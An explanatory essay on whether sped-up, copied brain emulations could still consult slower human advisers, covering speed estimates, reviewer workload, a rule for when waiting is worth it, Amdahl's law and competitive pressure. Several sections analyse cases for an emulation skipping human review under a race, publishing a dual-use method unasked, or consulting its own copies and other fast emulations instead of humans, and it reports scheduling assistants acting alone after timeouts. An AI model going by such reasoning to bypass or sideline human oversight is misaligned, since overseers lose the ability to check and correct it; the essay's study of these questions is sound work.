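# Whether sped-up and copied brain emulations could still consult slower humans

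## Why expect an emulated person to ask before acting?

A brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Creating one is often called uploading. In the standard version of the idea, set out in Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), builders scan a brain in fine detail, make a software model from the scan, and run the model on hardware powerful enough for it to behave essentially as the brain did. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that the builders would need a full inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but would not need to understand the mind they were copying.

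An emulation is more than a good imitation because it matches the person's behaviour through the same internal causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the contrasting example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model can write in the diarist's style and repeat the diarist's opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one. A true emulation would find the memory or report that it has none. This difference matters for safety because the worrying situations are ones that no diary covers.

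No human emulation exists. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a viable emulation would need a wiring diagram, certain non-neuronal cells and hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with experience, and no existing model has all of these. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest piece of human tissue researchers have mapped down to single synapses measures about one cubic millimetre. Whether anyone has emulated even a fruit fly is disputed. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company Eon Systems says it has connected an emulation of over 125,000 fly neurons to a simulated body. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) reviewed a later wave of virtual-fly demonstrations and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies", because a wiring diagram gives the number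 of connections between neurons but leaves out, among other things, their exact strength and delay. Claims about how an emulated person would behave are therefore arguments made without ever having observed one.

The original is the person whose brain is scanned. An emulation is software, so its operators can run it many times, and each running emulation of the same original is a copy. All the copies of one original form a clan, a term from the economist Robin Hanson. The speed-up, S, is how many times faster than a biological human an emulation thinks. Calendar time is the time that clocks and biological humans measure. Subjective time is the time an emulation lives through, and it equals calendar time multiplied by S while the program is running. At S = 1,000, an emulation lives through 1,000 days, or almost three years, in one calendar day. The figure of 1,000 is a round number for illustration,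 not a forecast of what hardware will allow.

### The hope that values come with the scan

The makers of an AI built from scratch have to give it goals, by design or through training, and afterwards they may be unable to tell which goals it has, or whether it has any. An emulation copies whatever in the original's brain produces kindness, shame or a sense of fairness, so nobody has to write those values down. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the record of a meeting of some thirty researchers near Oxford, describes the prospect as software intelligence that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". Salamon says of emulations, "They have our values", in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, and adds that fast emulations might turn a short lead over rivals into a long period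 of safety work.

Researchers dispute this case. The essay *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* grants that a finished emulation would be mostly aligned with human interests, but opposes the research because partial emulations would come first and AI developers would use them. It also questions whether the copy would be accurate. Where builders lack data on some mechanism, they may train a substitute until the whole emulation performs well, but the substitute may not work as the human brain does. The emulation might pass for the original for thirty seconds, then drift because it learns in an inhuman way. Foresight Institute recounts that earlier discussions of emulation raised the concern that the neuroscience might speed up AI without helping safety, and reached no consensus on it. An Asimov Press essayist who came to the subject mainly out of concern about AI risk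 is now less sure that emulation would reduce it.

*3. Uploading*, an essay in a series on AI and ethics, objects that someone can have human desires without caring about other people's. Stalin had human values, and people need locks and police because they are not reliably aligned with one another. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation*, a balanced profile from an organisation that gives career advice, counts inherited motives in emulation's favour, but doubts that they would last in a "weird, alien digital environment" and notes that humans can be selfish and cruel. The objection succeeds against emulations of ambitious or callous people. Defenders of emulation can answer it only by limiting their claim to emulations of people whom others already have good reason to trust.

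### When decency does not supply an answer

An emulation of a decent person could still get moral questions wrong, even if the scan were perfect. People form moral habits in ordinary life, where everyone ages at the same rate and exists only once. An emulation would face questions that nobody has had to face, such as whether she may switch off a copy of herself who disagrees with her, or whether she may spend a subjective year settling a matter for everybody when the rest of the world has had less than nine hours to think about it. She may have intuitions about such questions but no grounds for trusting them, and the original person would not have known the answers either.

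The reply starts from the fact that a person can recognise her own ignorance. Recognising that a situation is strange is easier than judging correctly what to do in it. A family doctor who cannot identify a rash may still see that it lies outside her experience. A person who notices this has reason to trust her own judgment less, and so to consult others before acting. If they understand the matter better, she can defer to them even if she still disagrees. If the action would affect many people, she can seek consensus, waiting until those people broadly agree. Meanwhile, she can prefer reversible actions, so that mistakes can be repaired.

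If this works, the scan only has to preserve a habit that many ordinary people already have, asking others when a situation seems unusual. That is a much smaller demand than containing correct answers to new moral questions. The main weakness is that the emulated person has to recognize when to ask. People who are wrong often feel sure of themselves, and someone who notices nothing unusual has no reason to ask.

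Well-meaning people also have a theoretical reason to consult others before acting. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members want only the common good, and in which each member could take a step that affects all the others. If each acts on private judgment, someone will take the step more often than is best, because only one person needs to overrate it. To use invented numbers, suppose ten researchers have the same dangerous discovery, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of wrongly thinking that releasing it would do good. The chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If release needs a majority of the ten, the chance drops to about one in 7,000.

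The same arithmetic can count against caution. Suppose the discovery is a good one, each of the ten researchers has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly objecting, and any single objection blocks release. Then they will suppress it 65 per cent of the time. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends people who go ahead alone, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support their principle. The theory therefore gives a reason to consult others, but not to give each of them a veto. The reason to consult is strongest for irreversible steps, since a withheld discovery can usually still be released later, though the delay harms patients who need it in the meantime.

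### What the researcher gets by asking

Suppose an emulated researcher, who was a biochemist before her scan, runs at S = 1,000. She has found a cheap, general method for designing proteins to order. Hospitals could use it to develop medicines in days, and a small malicious group could use it to make poisons. She has to decide whether to publish the method, which she could not withdraw afterward.

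She may lack information that others have. For example, she may not know whether the companies that manufacture proteins screen their orders, or whether another laboratory has already found the method, in which case her silence would achieve little. A true answer helps her whether it comes from a friend, a rival or a database.

She may instead have the facts but reason badly from them. Suppose she has concluded that only large laboratories could misuse the method because it requires an expensive instrument, and has overlooked a cheap substitute. She can't ask for this correction as she would ask for a fact, because she doesn't know that anything is missing. Someone who is likely to make different mistakes from hers has to read her argument and notice the gap.

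Even if the researcher's facts are complete, her reasoning is sound, and release would do good on balance, the danger would still fall on people who have had no say in it. They, or some body that acts for them, may have the right to decide whether to run the risk, and she can't get their permission by thinking for longer. She might confidently predict that a public health authority would agree, but a surgeon may not operate on a conscious patient merely because the patient would surely have consented. Who should hold this right is unsettled. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked, about AI in general, whether it would be safer to rely on a small group of wise overseers or on the judgment of the public. Goertzel favoured the public. The write-up is more doubtful, because average voters may not have the information they would need.

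Information, correction and permission often come from different people, though they are easy to confuse because a single conversation can supply all three. An outside referee may find the flaw in the researcher's argument but have no authority to approve anything, and the director of her institute may sign the approval without reading the argument.

### Answers in time, from people who are not her

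Consulting other people makes the researcher safer only if they can answer before she has to act and are independent of her, meaning that their knowledge, habits and blind spots don't simply duplicate hers. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a discussion of Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, gives speed and copying as the two reasons uploads might become very powerful. Speed also weakens the first condition, and copying weakens the second.

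Speed makes it harder for the researcher to get an answer in time. If a safety board takes seven calendar days to reply, she waits 7,000 subjective days, about nineteen years. Even a ten-minute telephone call with a colleague takes her a week. If her deadline lies in the outside world, the board has as long to answer as it ever had, and she needs patience. The danger is greater when the pressing events run at her own speed, for instance because another emulation is close to the same discovery. Copying makes it harder to get independent opinions. The researcher could start a hundred copies of herself and have their opinions the same subjective afternoon, but they had the same teachers and read the same papers, so if she has missed the cheap substitute, they probably have too. Voting among the copies can't remove this shared error. The figure of one in 7,000 held for ten people who err independently.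 Ten who always err together will release the dangerous discovery one time in ten, as often as one person would.

Copies do not behave exactly alike. Sandberg and Bostrom expect emulations of one brain to diverge through noise and chaotic dynamics, while staying within the range of what the original might have done under the same disturbances. A copy who reads the argument afresh may therefore catch a slip of attention. She is much less likely to catch an error that comes from the original's training, and she brings no new facts unless the researcher sends her to look for them. Her consent also adds little. *3. Uploading* proposes that all copies of a person share the original's one vote, in which case a hundred approvals from the researcher's copies would count only as the researcher's own.

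The two threats also reinforce each other. If the researcher wants an answer within six hours of her own time, a biological human has about twenty-two seconds to respond. Another emulation running at her speed has the full six hours, and the easiest one for her to find is a copy of herself.

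## How fast could emulations run, and how long would a human answer take?

Estimates of how fast an emulation could run range from about human speed to a million times faster, and the speed determines whether asking a human is a small nuisance or close to impossible. If an emulation phones a human colleague for ten minutes, the call takes 50 minutes of her own time at S = 5 and 19 years at S = 1,000,000. No human emulation exists to time, so the estimates rest on forecasts, calculations about computer parts, and tests of much simpler brain models.

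### From fast circuits to a million-fold speed-up

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson argues from the switching times of circuits that a million-fold speed-up is feasible. A neuron can fire at most about a thousand times a second, so a second of thought contains at most about a thousand firings in sequence, however many neurons fire in parallel. An ordinary processor completes a billion or more cycles a second. If purpose-built hardware could compute one round of firing for all the neurons in each cycle, it would simulate a second of thought in a millionth of a second.

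Hanson forecasts that most emulations in a future economy would run within a factor of four of 1,000 times human speed, or between 250 and 4,000 times, and that the first ones would run near human speed. The higher figure of a million comes from the speed of single circuits. An emulated brain also has to store its memories and pass signals between its parts, and a processor that switches in a billionth of a second may still spend most of its time waiting for data.

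An emulation's speed depends first on how much computation a brain requires, which is uncertain. Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs. They cite Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second for one human brain at normal speed. The American supercomputer El Capitan performs about 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. On processing power alone, it could run the least demanding of these emulations 1,740 times faster than a person thinks, and the most demanding one more than 500 billion times slower.

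### What brain simulations have managed

The closest thing to a speed test at human scale is a simulation of 86 billion neurons by Lu, Du and colleagues at Fudan University, described in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022). It ran on 14,012 GPUs, the type of processor that runs most AI systems. One second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute when the neurons fired about 7 times a second on average, 78.8 seconds when they fired 15 times a second and 118.8 seconds at 30. The simulation therefore ran at between 1/65 and about 1/120 of human speed.

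It was also far simpler than a brain. Lu and colleagues used MRI scans of a member of their team, but such scans show only roughly how strongly regions connect, so the result was not an emulation of him. The model treated each neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs. It gave a neuron at most 1,000 inputs on average, where the real number may reach 10,000, and it left out learning. It advanced in steps of one millisecond, ten times the 0.1 milliseconds that Zanichelli and colleagues give as typical. After one simulated second, the neurons' voltages were off by around 5 per cent compared with a run using a much finer step, and the errors tended to grow in longer runs. Lu and colleagues judged this acceptable for matching brain scans taken every 0.8 seconds. An emulation that has to remain the same person for years would need a more accurate model, which would run more slowly.

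*Digital Twin Brain* (2023), a paper on the same simulation platform, states that no technology at the time could run a nearly complete human brain model with realistic structure faster than real time. It attributes this limit to memory and communication rather than calculation. Each neuron sends tiny signals to thousands of others, many of them on other chips. In a more recent whole-brain run, messages between processes averaged 357 bytes, while network links typically need packets of several thousand bytes to approach full speed.

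In that run, from September 2026, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026, *CerebroSim*) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal to one another, on 18,432 linked computers of the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. S cannot be calculated from their headline results, which concern size and efficiency, but the results do show how much extra hardware helps. Increasing the number of computers from 4,608 to 18,432 made the whole-brain model run nearly four times as fast, achieving 94 per cent of the ideal gain. With half a brain on the same 18,432 computers, efficiency fell to 71 per cent, because each computer had too little calculation to keep it busy while messages were in transit.

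One of Feng and colleagues' memory savings would not work for an emulation. They draw synapses at random, so their program can recreate each one from a stored seed number when a signal arrives instead of keeping it in memory. In a smaller test, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8 per cent of the original. A person's synapses hold what she has learned and can't be recreated from a random seed, so an emulation has to store them and change them as she learns.

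Much higher speeds are possible for very small pieces of brain. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, report a record of 22.7 times real time for a standard model of about 77,000 neurons, which represents the tissue under one square millimetre of cortex. At that speed, a day of activity takes about an hour to simulate. They used four chips that keep all their data in fast memory beside each processor. With eight chips, the speed dropped to 15.6 times real time at best, because signals had further to travel and each processor already had little to do.

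The record is also rising slowly. The previous one, from 2023, was about 20 times real time, and researchers in the field hope to reach 100. The method would be hard to scale to a whole brain. Each chip holds about 0.9 gigabytes, and Schöfmann and colleagues use seven bytes per synapse, so 100 trillion synapses would fill about 780,000 chips. Doubling the number of chips from four to eight already slowed the model down.

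Neuromorphic chips have circuits that imitate the way neurons signal, but each design so far lacks something a fast emulation needs. SpiNNaker, built for steps of one millisecond, at first took 20 seconds to simulate each second of the same cortical model at the finer step. A later team reached real time, but only by redistributing the work in a way that suited that particular model. Intel's Loihi and IBM's TrueNorth restrict how precisely a connection's strength can be set and how neurons can behave. The analog chip BrainScaleS-2, which its designers describe as an accelerated system, has 131,072 synapses. By Schöfmann and colleagues' count, the small cortical model alone would need more than 2,000 of these chips, and at the same rate 100 trillion synapses would need about 760 million. Intel's Hala Point system is larger, with 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, but that is about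 one eight-hundredth of the synapses in Feng and colleagues' model.

### A ceiling of about five on present hardware

Zanichelli and colleagues consider a moderately detailed emulation, in which each neuron has five electrically linked compartments and synapses weaken with use and then recover. They conclude that running it at human speed would take a large GPU cluster, though one within reach of the biggest AI companies, and that this "may be feasible in the not-too-distant future". The same kind of arithmetic gives a rough upper limit on how much faster an emulation could run on such a cluster with good software.

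The number of chips the emulation needs depends on how much memory its synapses take up. Zanichelli and colleagues' case leaves out the lasting changes in synapses that form memories, so an emulation built to it could receive advice but not retain it. With learning included, each synapse might take 20 bytes, so an assumed 170 trillion synapses would take 3.4 million gigabytes. The Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, holds 80 gigabytes, so about 42,000 would be needed. Dropping the weakest half of the synapses would cut that to about 20,000, but nobody has shown that a person could lose half her synapses and keep her character. The synapse count is also uncertain. *Digital Twin Brain* gives 1,000 trillion, in which case even the pruned brain would need about 125,000 GPUs.

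Time steps then limit the speed. The program advances the brain by 0.1 milliseconds at a time, so each second of thought takes 10,000 steps. Neurons on one chip affect neurons on others, so in the simplest arrangement every chip has to finish its step and exchange signals before any chip starts the next. Each step can take at most 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) at human speed, or 100/S microseconds at S times human speed.

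With 20,000 GPUs, each one simulates 4.3 million neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that one detailed compartment requires a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond. At 700, a neuron with five compartments requires 350 operations per 0.1-millisecond step, and all the neurons on a GPU require about 1.5 billion. A GPU that performs roughly 130 trillion suitable operations per second takes between 11 and 12 microseconds to do this. At S = 5, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves eight or nine microseconds for signals and synapses. At S = 10, a step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short for the neuron calculation alone.

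The result, about five, is the maximum S for one particular cluster. An operator with more money could spread the same brain over twice as many GPUs, which would halve the calculation time and make S = 10 feasible if the network were fast enough. The network sets a separate, looser limit. Feng and colleagues measured 1.07 microseconds for a message to make a single hop across LineShine's network. If the chips must exchange signals at every step, S cannot exceed about 93 even with infinitely fast processors, and the limit is lower when messages need several hops, as they often do.

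Chips could exchange signals less often than at every step, however, because a computer can work alone for as long as the shortest delay on the connections that reach it from elsewhere, as Schöfmann and colleagues explain. Signals between distant brain regions take several milliseconds or more. If designers could place neighbouring neurons together, so that no signal between chips arrived in less than one millisecond of brain time, the chips would need to exchange signals only every tenth step, and the network limit would rise to about 930. Feng and colleagues already use such delays to send signals early, while the processors are still calculating. Present networks could therefore, in principle, support a speed-up close to 1,000, but nowhere near a million, because a single hop would take more than a subjective second at that speed.

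In other respects the figure of five is generous. It assumes software that updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it. If the program read every synapse at every step, running at human speed would require moving 27 billion gigabytes per second, more than the combined memory bandwidth of eight million H100s. Zanichelli and colleagues expect updating on demand to reduce calculation by a couple of orders of magnitude, but they say that most GPU software cannot yet do it and that the saving shrinks when many neurons fire at once. S = 5 is also between 325 and 600 times faster than the runs measured by Lu and colleagues, whose model was much simpler.

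| Case | Speed-up S | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson, upper range | 1,000,000 | Reasoning from circuit switching times |
| Hanson, most emulations | 250 to 4,000 | Forecast for an economy of emulations |
| Hanson, first emulations | About 1 | Forecast |
| Detailed human brain on 20,000 GPUs | About 5 at most | Arithmetic from memory, processing and network limits |
| Schöfmann and colleagues | 22.7 | Measurement, 77,000 simple neurons |
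| Lu and colleagues | 1/120 to 1/65 | Measurement, 86 billion simple neurons |

Hanson's higher figures assume mature hardware built for emulation, while the ceiling of five applies to chips that companies bought to train AI. The two approaches roughly agree on the first emulations.

How long it would take to get from S = 5 to S = 1,000 depends on which part of the computer limits its speed. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, processing power has grown about threefold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of connections between chips only 1.4-fold. At those rates, a 200-fold gain would take about 10 years if processing is the limit, 23 years if memory is and 31 years if the connections are. This is a crude extrapolation, and the gain could come sooner if a new design put memory and processing together or if emulations turned out to need much less detail. Still,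 it suggests that emulations would reach S = 5 and S = 1,000 in different periods, and that the first emulated people could consult human advisers fairly easily.

### The wait for an answer

The subjective wait is S multiplied by the reply time. The waits in the table are for an emulation that keeps running, although she could pause instead.

| Human process | S = 5 | S = 1,000 | S = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
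| Ten-minute call | 50 minutes | 7 days | 19 years |
| Reply after one day | 5 days | 2.7 years | 2,700 years |
| One-year legislative process | 5 years | 1,000 years | 1,000,000 years |

At S = 5, emulations can still consult humans in the usual ways. The emulated biochemist who wonders whether to publish her protein-design method can ring a colleague before lunch and have an answer in the afternoon. If the reply takes a day, she waits a working week, no longer than she might for a reply by post. Only slow institutions become a serious burden, and people already wait five years for some laws.

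Consulting humans gradually becomes less practical as the speed-up S rises, and slower kinds of advice become impractical at lower values of S. A one-day reply takes a subjective month at S = 30 and a subjective year at S = 365, while a ten-minute call does not take a subjective month until S is above 4,000. At S = 1,000, a one-day reply takes almost three subjective years, as long as many research projects. A law that takes a year to pass would take 1,000 subjective years, which is longer than England has had a parliament.

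Answers are also more likely to be out of date after a long wait. Suppose a referee needs one hour to read the biochemist's argument. At S = 5, the biochemist lives through five hours in that time, and her argument is probably much the same by the end. At S = 1,000, she lives through almost six weeks. Unless she has set the matter aside, she may have found the cheap substitute for the expensive instrument herself, or changed the method so that the referee's objection no longer applies.

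### Distance and human thinking time

Part of any wait is signal travel time. The world is effectively larger for a fast mind, because signals cover less distance in each of its subjective seconds. This effect is called subjective relativity. At S = 1,000,000, light covers only 300 metres in a subjective second, a little more than an airliner covers in an ordinary one.

A message to the other side of the world and back typically takes about a quarter of a second. An emulation would experience that delay as just over one second at S = 5, about four minutes at S = 1,000 and nearly three days at S = 1,000,000. At the last of these speeds, it would have to plan around the arrival of messages, as people did with letters before the telegraph.

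For a conversation with a biological human, though, the travel time hardly matters. If the two speakers alternate 20 times in a ten-minute call, signals take up at most about five of the 600 seconds. The human spends the rest listening, thinking and speaking. At S = 1,000, a perfect network would shorten the biochemist's week-long call by little more than an hour. Moving her computer into the same building as the safety board would save no more time than that.

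When two emulations run at the same speed, neither has to wait for a human to think, so the only added delay is the time messages take to travel. At S = 1,000, the biochemist can talk normally with another emulation in her own building and exchange messages with one on another continent about every four minutes. At S = 1,000,000, she waits seconds for a reply from a colleague in the same building and days for one from a colleague overseas, so she can get advice most easily from emulations running nearby, quite possibly her own copies.

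The amount of data that reaches a fast mind in each subjective second shrinks too. A connection that carries a billion bits per second delivers a million bits per subjective second at S = 1,000, which is enough for reading text. At S = 1,000,000 it delivers a thousand, less than an old dial-up modem. A very fast emulation would therefore keep a large library on her own machine. She could look up at once what humans had written before she began, but she would still have to ask a particular official for an opinion of her new method or for permission.

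### How many reviewers the copies would need

Even an emulation that is willing to wait needs a human who is free to answer, and more copies ask more questions. Suppose each of N copies runs at S times human speed and asks one question per subjective week, and each question takes a human an hour to answer. Each copy then asks S questions per calendar week, so together the copies create N × S hours of human work. If each reviewer works 40 hours a week, answering every question takes N × S / 40 reviewers.

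Fifty copies at S = 5 ask 250 questions a week, enough work for about six full-time reviewers. A hospital ethics office or a journal could operate at that scale. A thousand copies at S = 1,000 ask a million questions a week, enough for 25,000 reviewers, who would also have to understand the copies' work, such as protein design.

The formula implies that each copy needs S/40 full-time reviewers. At S = 5, one reviewer can serve eight copies. At S = 40, each copy needs one reviewer, and at S = 1,000 each needs 25. Both assumptions behind these numbers are invented, and the number of reviewers changes in proportion to each. If most questions were routine and took two minutes, the thousand copies at S = 1,000 would need about 830 reviewers. If each copy asked a question every subjective day, as a new employee might, and each question took an hour, they would need 175,000.

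With only 100 reviewers, the thousand fast copies would get replies to 4,000 of their million weekly questions, or one in 250. Each copy would receive an answer about once every five subjective years. She would have little reason to keep asking, and she could not know beforehand which of her questions a human would answer.

Hiring more people clears the queue but does not make anyone read faster. Even with 25,000 reviewers on duty, a copy at S = 1,000 experiences a wait of almost six weeks while one of them reads for an hour. Office hours add further delay. A question that arrives at five on a Friday afternoon waits 64 hours until nine on Monday, which is about 13 days for a copy at S = 5 and more than seven years at S = 1,000. Staffing nights and weekends would remove this extra delay, but keeping one desk open all week takes at least four people.

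The load depends on N × S, the total subjective time of all the copies, so limiting speed alone does not cap it. Two hundred thousand copies at S = 5 would ask as many questions as a thousand copies at S = 1,000, though each would wait five subjective hours for an hour's work instead of six weeks. For the first emulations, the price of hardware would probably limit the number of copies too. At 20,000 GPUs each, fifty copies would need a million GPUs, ten times as many as the Colossus cluster that Zanichelli and colleagues use for comparison. An operator would need just as many chips to run the copies slowly, because memory determines the number. At S = 5, the same chips would produce five times as much thinking as at human speed, and five times as many questions.

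## Why would a fast emulation not simply wait?

An emulation does not have to live through the years that a slow reply seems to take. She is a program, so her operator can save her state, stop her, and restart her when the answer arrives. If the emulated biochemist pauses after sending her question to the safety board, the board's reply seven days later will seem immediate to her. While paused, she doesn't get bored, and her argument doesn't change while the referee is reading it. She could also slow down to S = 1 for an afternoon and hold an ordinary telephone conversation.

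Pausing would probably be cheap. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects that emulations could afford to archive a copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes, and that they would change speed by changing hardware. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he warns that moving to different hardware could be costly, and that even a very slow emulation has to pay to store its mental state. These are forecasts, but nothing in them suggests that a week's pause would be hard to arrange.

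Speed alone therefore does not cut emulations off from humans, because an emulation can pause while she waits for a reply. At S = 1,000, a one-day wait lasts almost three subjective years only if she keeps running. Whether she does depends on what she and her operator would lose by pausing.

### When a reply is worth the delay

A simple rule compares what advice is worth with what the delay costs. She should ask if

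(p − q) × L > c × T

where p is the chance that she makes a serious error without advice, q is the chance that she makes it with advice, L is the loss if she does, c is the cost of each calendar day of delay, and T is the reply time in calendar days.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the biochemist has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong to publish her protein-design method, that the board's advice would cut this to 4 per cent, and that a wrong decision would kill 5,000 people. The advice would then save 0.06 × 5,000, or 300, lives on average. If two people die for each day without the method because medicines arrive later, a seven-day wait would lead to 14 deaths. She should ask the board and be willing to wait up to 150 days for the answer.

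Her speed S does not appear in the rule, so she would reach the same decision at S = 1 and at S = 1,000,000, provided that she pauses. Delay also does less harm than someone who has just made a discovery may think. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) repeats Bostrom's point that a discovery is worth only as much as having the solution earlier than it would otherwise have come. By the same reasoning, if she waits a week, the world loses only one week of the method.

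The rule covers information and the correction of errors, but not permission. If the people at risk have a right to decide, the biochemist can't override that right by calculating that their answer would come too late to be worth having.

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, developed a fuller version of the rule for software assistants that can either make a decision or hand it to a human. They value a decision made at time t as its expected quality minus a penalty for waiting until t. The human's reply time is uncertain, so the calculation weights each possible reply time by its probability. The assistant can then compare plans, such as asking, waiting five minutes, and deciding alone if no answer has come.

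They had learned from experience that simpler rules fail. Their research group at the University of Southern California used the assistants to reschedule meetings and order lunch. In early tests, an assistant that had handed over a decision waited indefinitely while the other people sat in the meeting room. The group then added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant acted alone. One assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the limit expired. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

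Scerri and colleagues solved this by adding a further kind of action, which gains time but has a drawback. One long postponement annoys people once and gives the absent human an hour to answer. The stakes in a scheduling system are tiny, and the assistants were nothing like people, but the biochemist's choice has the same structure. Besides waiting in silence or publishing, she could release the designs of a few medicines without the method behind them, which would reduce the harm from each day's delay while the board deliberates.

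### How a rival's speed raises the cost

How much harm a delay does depends on what everyone else does in the meantime. Suppose a careless laboratory is working on the same method and will publish it as soon as it succeeds. The biochemist could publish the method now, with a list of dangerous designs that manufacturers should refuse to make. If the other laboratory publishes first, without the list, 5,000 people will die.

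Suppose also that the rival would need three subjective years on average, with an equal chance of success on each subjective day. If the rival works at human speed, it has about a 0.6 per cent chance of succeeding during the board's seven days. The expected loss is 32 lives, or 46 with the 14 from delayed medicines, which is far below the 300 that the advice is worth. At S = 5, the rival lives through 35 days and has a 3 per cent chance, so the total expected loss rises to about 171 lives. At S = 1,000, it lives through 7,000 days and is almost certain to succeed, so the expected loss from waiting is about 5,000 lives, and under the rule the biochemist should publish without asking.

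With these numbers, waiting for the board stops being the better choice once the rival's speed passes about S = 9. Other numbers would move the threshold, but it would still depend on the rival's speed, not hers. A biologically human biochemist facing a rival at S = 1,000 would have the same reason not to wait. Pausing herself would not help the emulation, because the rival would keep working.

Other fast emulations in her field also make the advice worse. If they run at S = 1,000, they do nineteen years of work while the board considers her question for a week. Her own argument has not changed, but what the board knows about who can already make what may be badly out of date by the time it replies. In the rule, this moves q up towards p, which makes the advice worth less.

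Delay may become more expensive even without a race. Hanson estimates that an economy of emulations would double in size every few weeks. If it doubled every three weeks, it would grow by 26 per cent in one week, about as much as an economy growing at 3 per cent a year grows in eight years. Investors in such an economy would regard a one-week review roughly as investors today would regard an eight-year one. Hanson derives this growth rate mainly from the time factories need to duplicate their own mass and attributes little of it to the speed of emulated minds, so slower emulations would face much the same pressure.

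### Ten questions in a subjective year

A single pause adds little calendar time, but a project may need several. Suppose the biochemist's next project takes one subjective year of work, and she stops ten times to consult a human who takes one calendar day to reply. At S = 1,000, the work takes just under nine hours of calendar time and the pauses take ten days. She finishes 365 days of work in about 10.4 calendar days, so her effective speed-up is about 35. At S = 5, the work takes 73 calendar days and the whole project takes 83, for an effective speed-up of about 4.4.

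| Speed-up while running | Ten consultations | One consultation | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 35 | 267 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 36.5 | 365 | 1,000,000 |

Computer designers know this pattern as Amdahl's law. If one part of a job can't be sped up, that part eventually determines how long the whole job takes. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40 per cent of the instructions in typical computing work went on managing data. He thought a dedicated machine might halve this share, but that the work had to be done in sequence, so adding processors could make computing at most five to seven times faster. Dive into Systems' *Parallel Performance Basics* gives the modern textbook form, in which a program that is 1 per cent sequential can't run more than 100 times faster, even on a million processor cores.

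Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing improves by nearly as much. For the biochemist's operator, the human adviser is the slow part. If the project includes ten consultations, faster hardware that raises S from 1,000 to 1,000,000 shortens it by about nine hours, while dropping the consultations shortens it by ten days.

The temptation to skip consultations therefore grows with speed. At S = 5, an emulation who never asks a human finishes about 12 per cent sooner than one who asks ten times. A careful employer might accept that delay for the sake of safety, and many employers already accept longer ones. At S = 1,000, the emulation who never asks finishes 28 times as fast as the one who asks ten times.

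Better planning can recover some of the loss. If none of the ten questions depends on the answer to another, the biochemist can send them together and wait one day instead of ten. If they depend on one another, she can work on other projects during the waits. With about 28 projects in hand, she would get through as much work as if she never had to wait, though each project would still take more than ten days. But her advisers would receive about 27 questions a day from her instead of one. If each took an hour to answer, she alone would keep more than three people busy.

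### Pressure to keep up

Sandberg uses the term "time compression" for the shrinking time that computers need for a given task, and he examines its effects on people and institutions. He notes that nothing would change if everything accelerated equally, so the problems come from differences in speed. In what he calls "fastest takes all" competition, being first matters more than quality, which gives competitors reason to cut back on quality and safety. He cites a model in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI. When safety work slows a team down, each team's best response to the others tends to produce an unsafe system.

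Financial markets show that competition can make checking unprofitable. Delays in automated trading fell from about a second at the turn of the century to milliseconds by 2010, and Sandberg cites a claim that a one-millisecond advantage could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. In 2013, oil prices jumped after the Israeli military posted a tweet commemorating the start of a war 40 years earlier, which trading programs apparently took for current news. A trader who stopped to check the tweet would have understood it correctly but traded too late. Sandberg adds that once prices were moving, it was no longer rational to act on the truth alone. These were simple programs in a market that rewards speed unusually well, so the example doesn't show that emulated people would give up checking wherever they compete.

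Much work doesn't reward speed in this way, because many tasks have a due date and finishing early brings little benefit. If a new drug needs a two-year hospital trial, a biochemist who designs the drug in an hour instead of a week gains the hospital almost nothing. Sandberg himself expects competitors in ordinary markets to stop accelerating once extra speed costs more than it brings in. The pressure not to wait would be strongest where a small lead decides the outcome, as it can in trading, war and the race to a dangerous discovery.

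Speed also affects whom people choose to talk to. The slowest participant sets the pace of a conversation, and Sandberg suggests that this may lead fast systems to deal mostly with one another and limit their contact with humans. Engineers already design programs to make few requests to slow components, and organisations sideline people who respond slowly. The biochemist would have a large incentive to do the same. If she took her ten questions to another emulation at S = 1,000 instead of to humans, and it needed a subjective day for each, her project would take nine calendar hours instead of ten days. Her effective speed-up would be about 973, a loss of less than 3 per cent.

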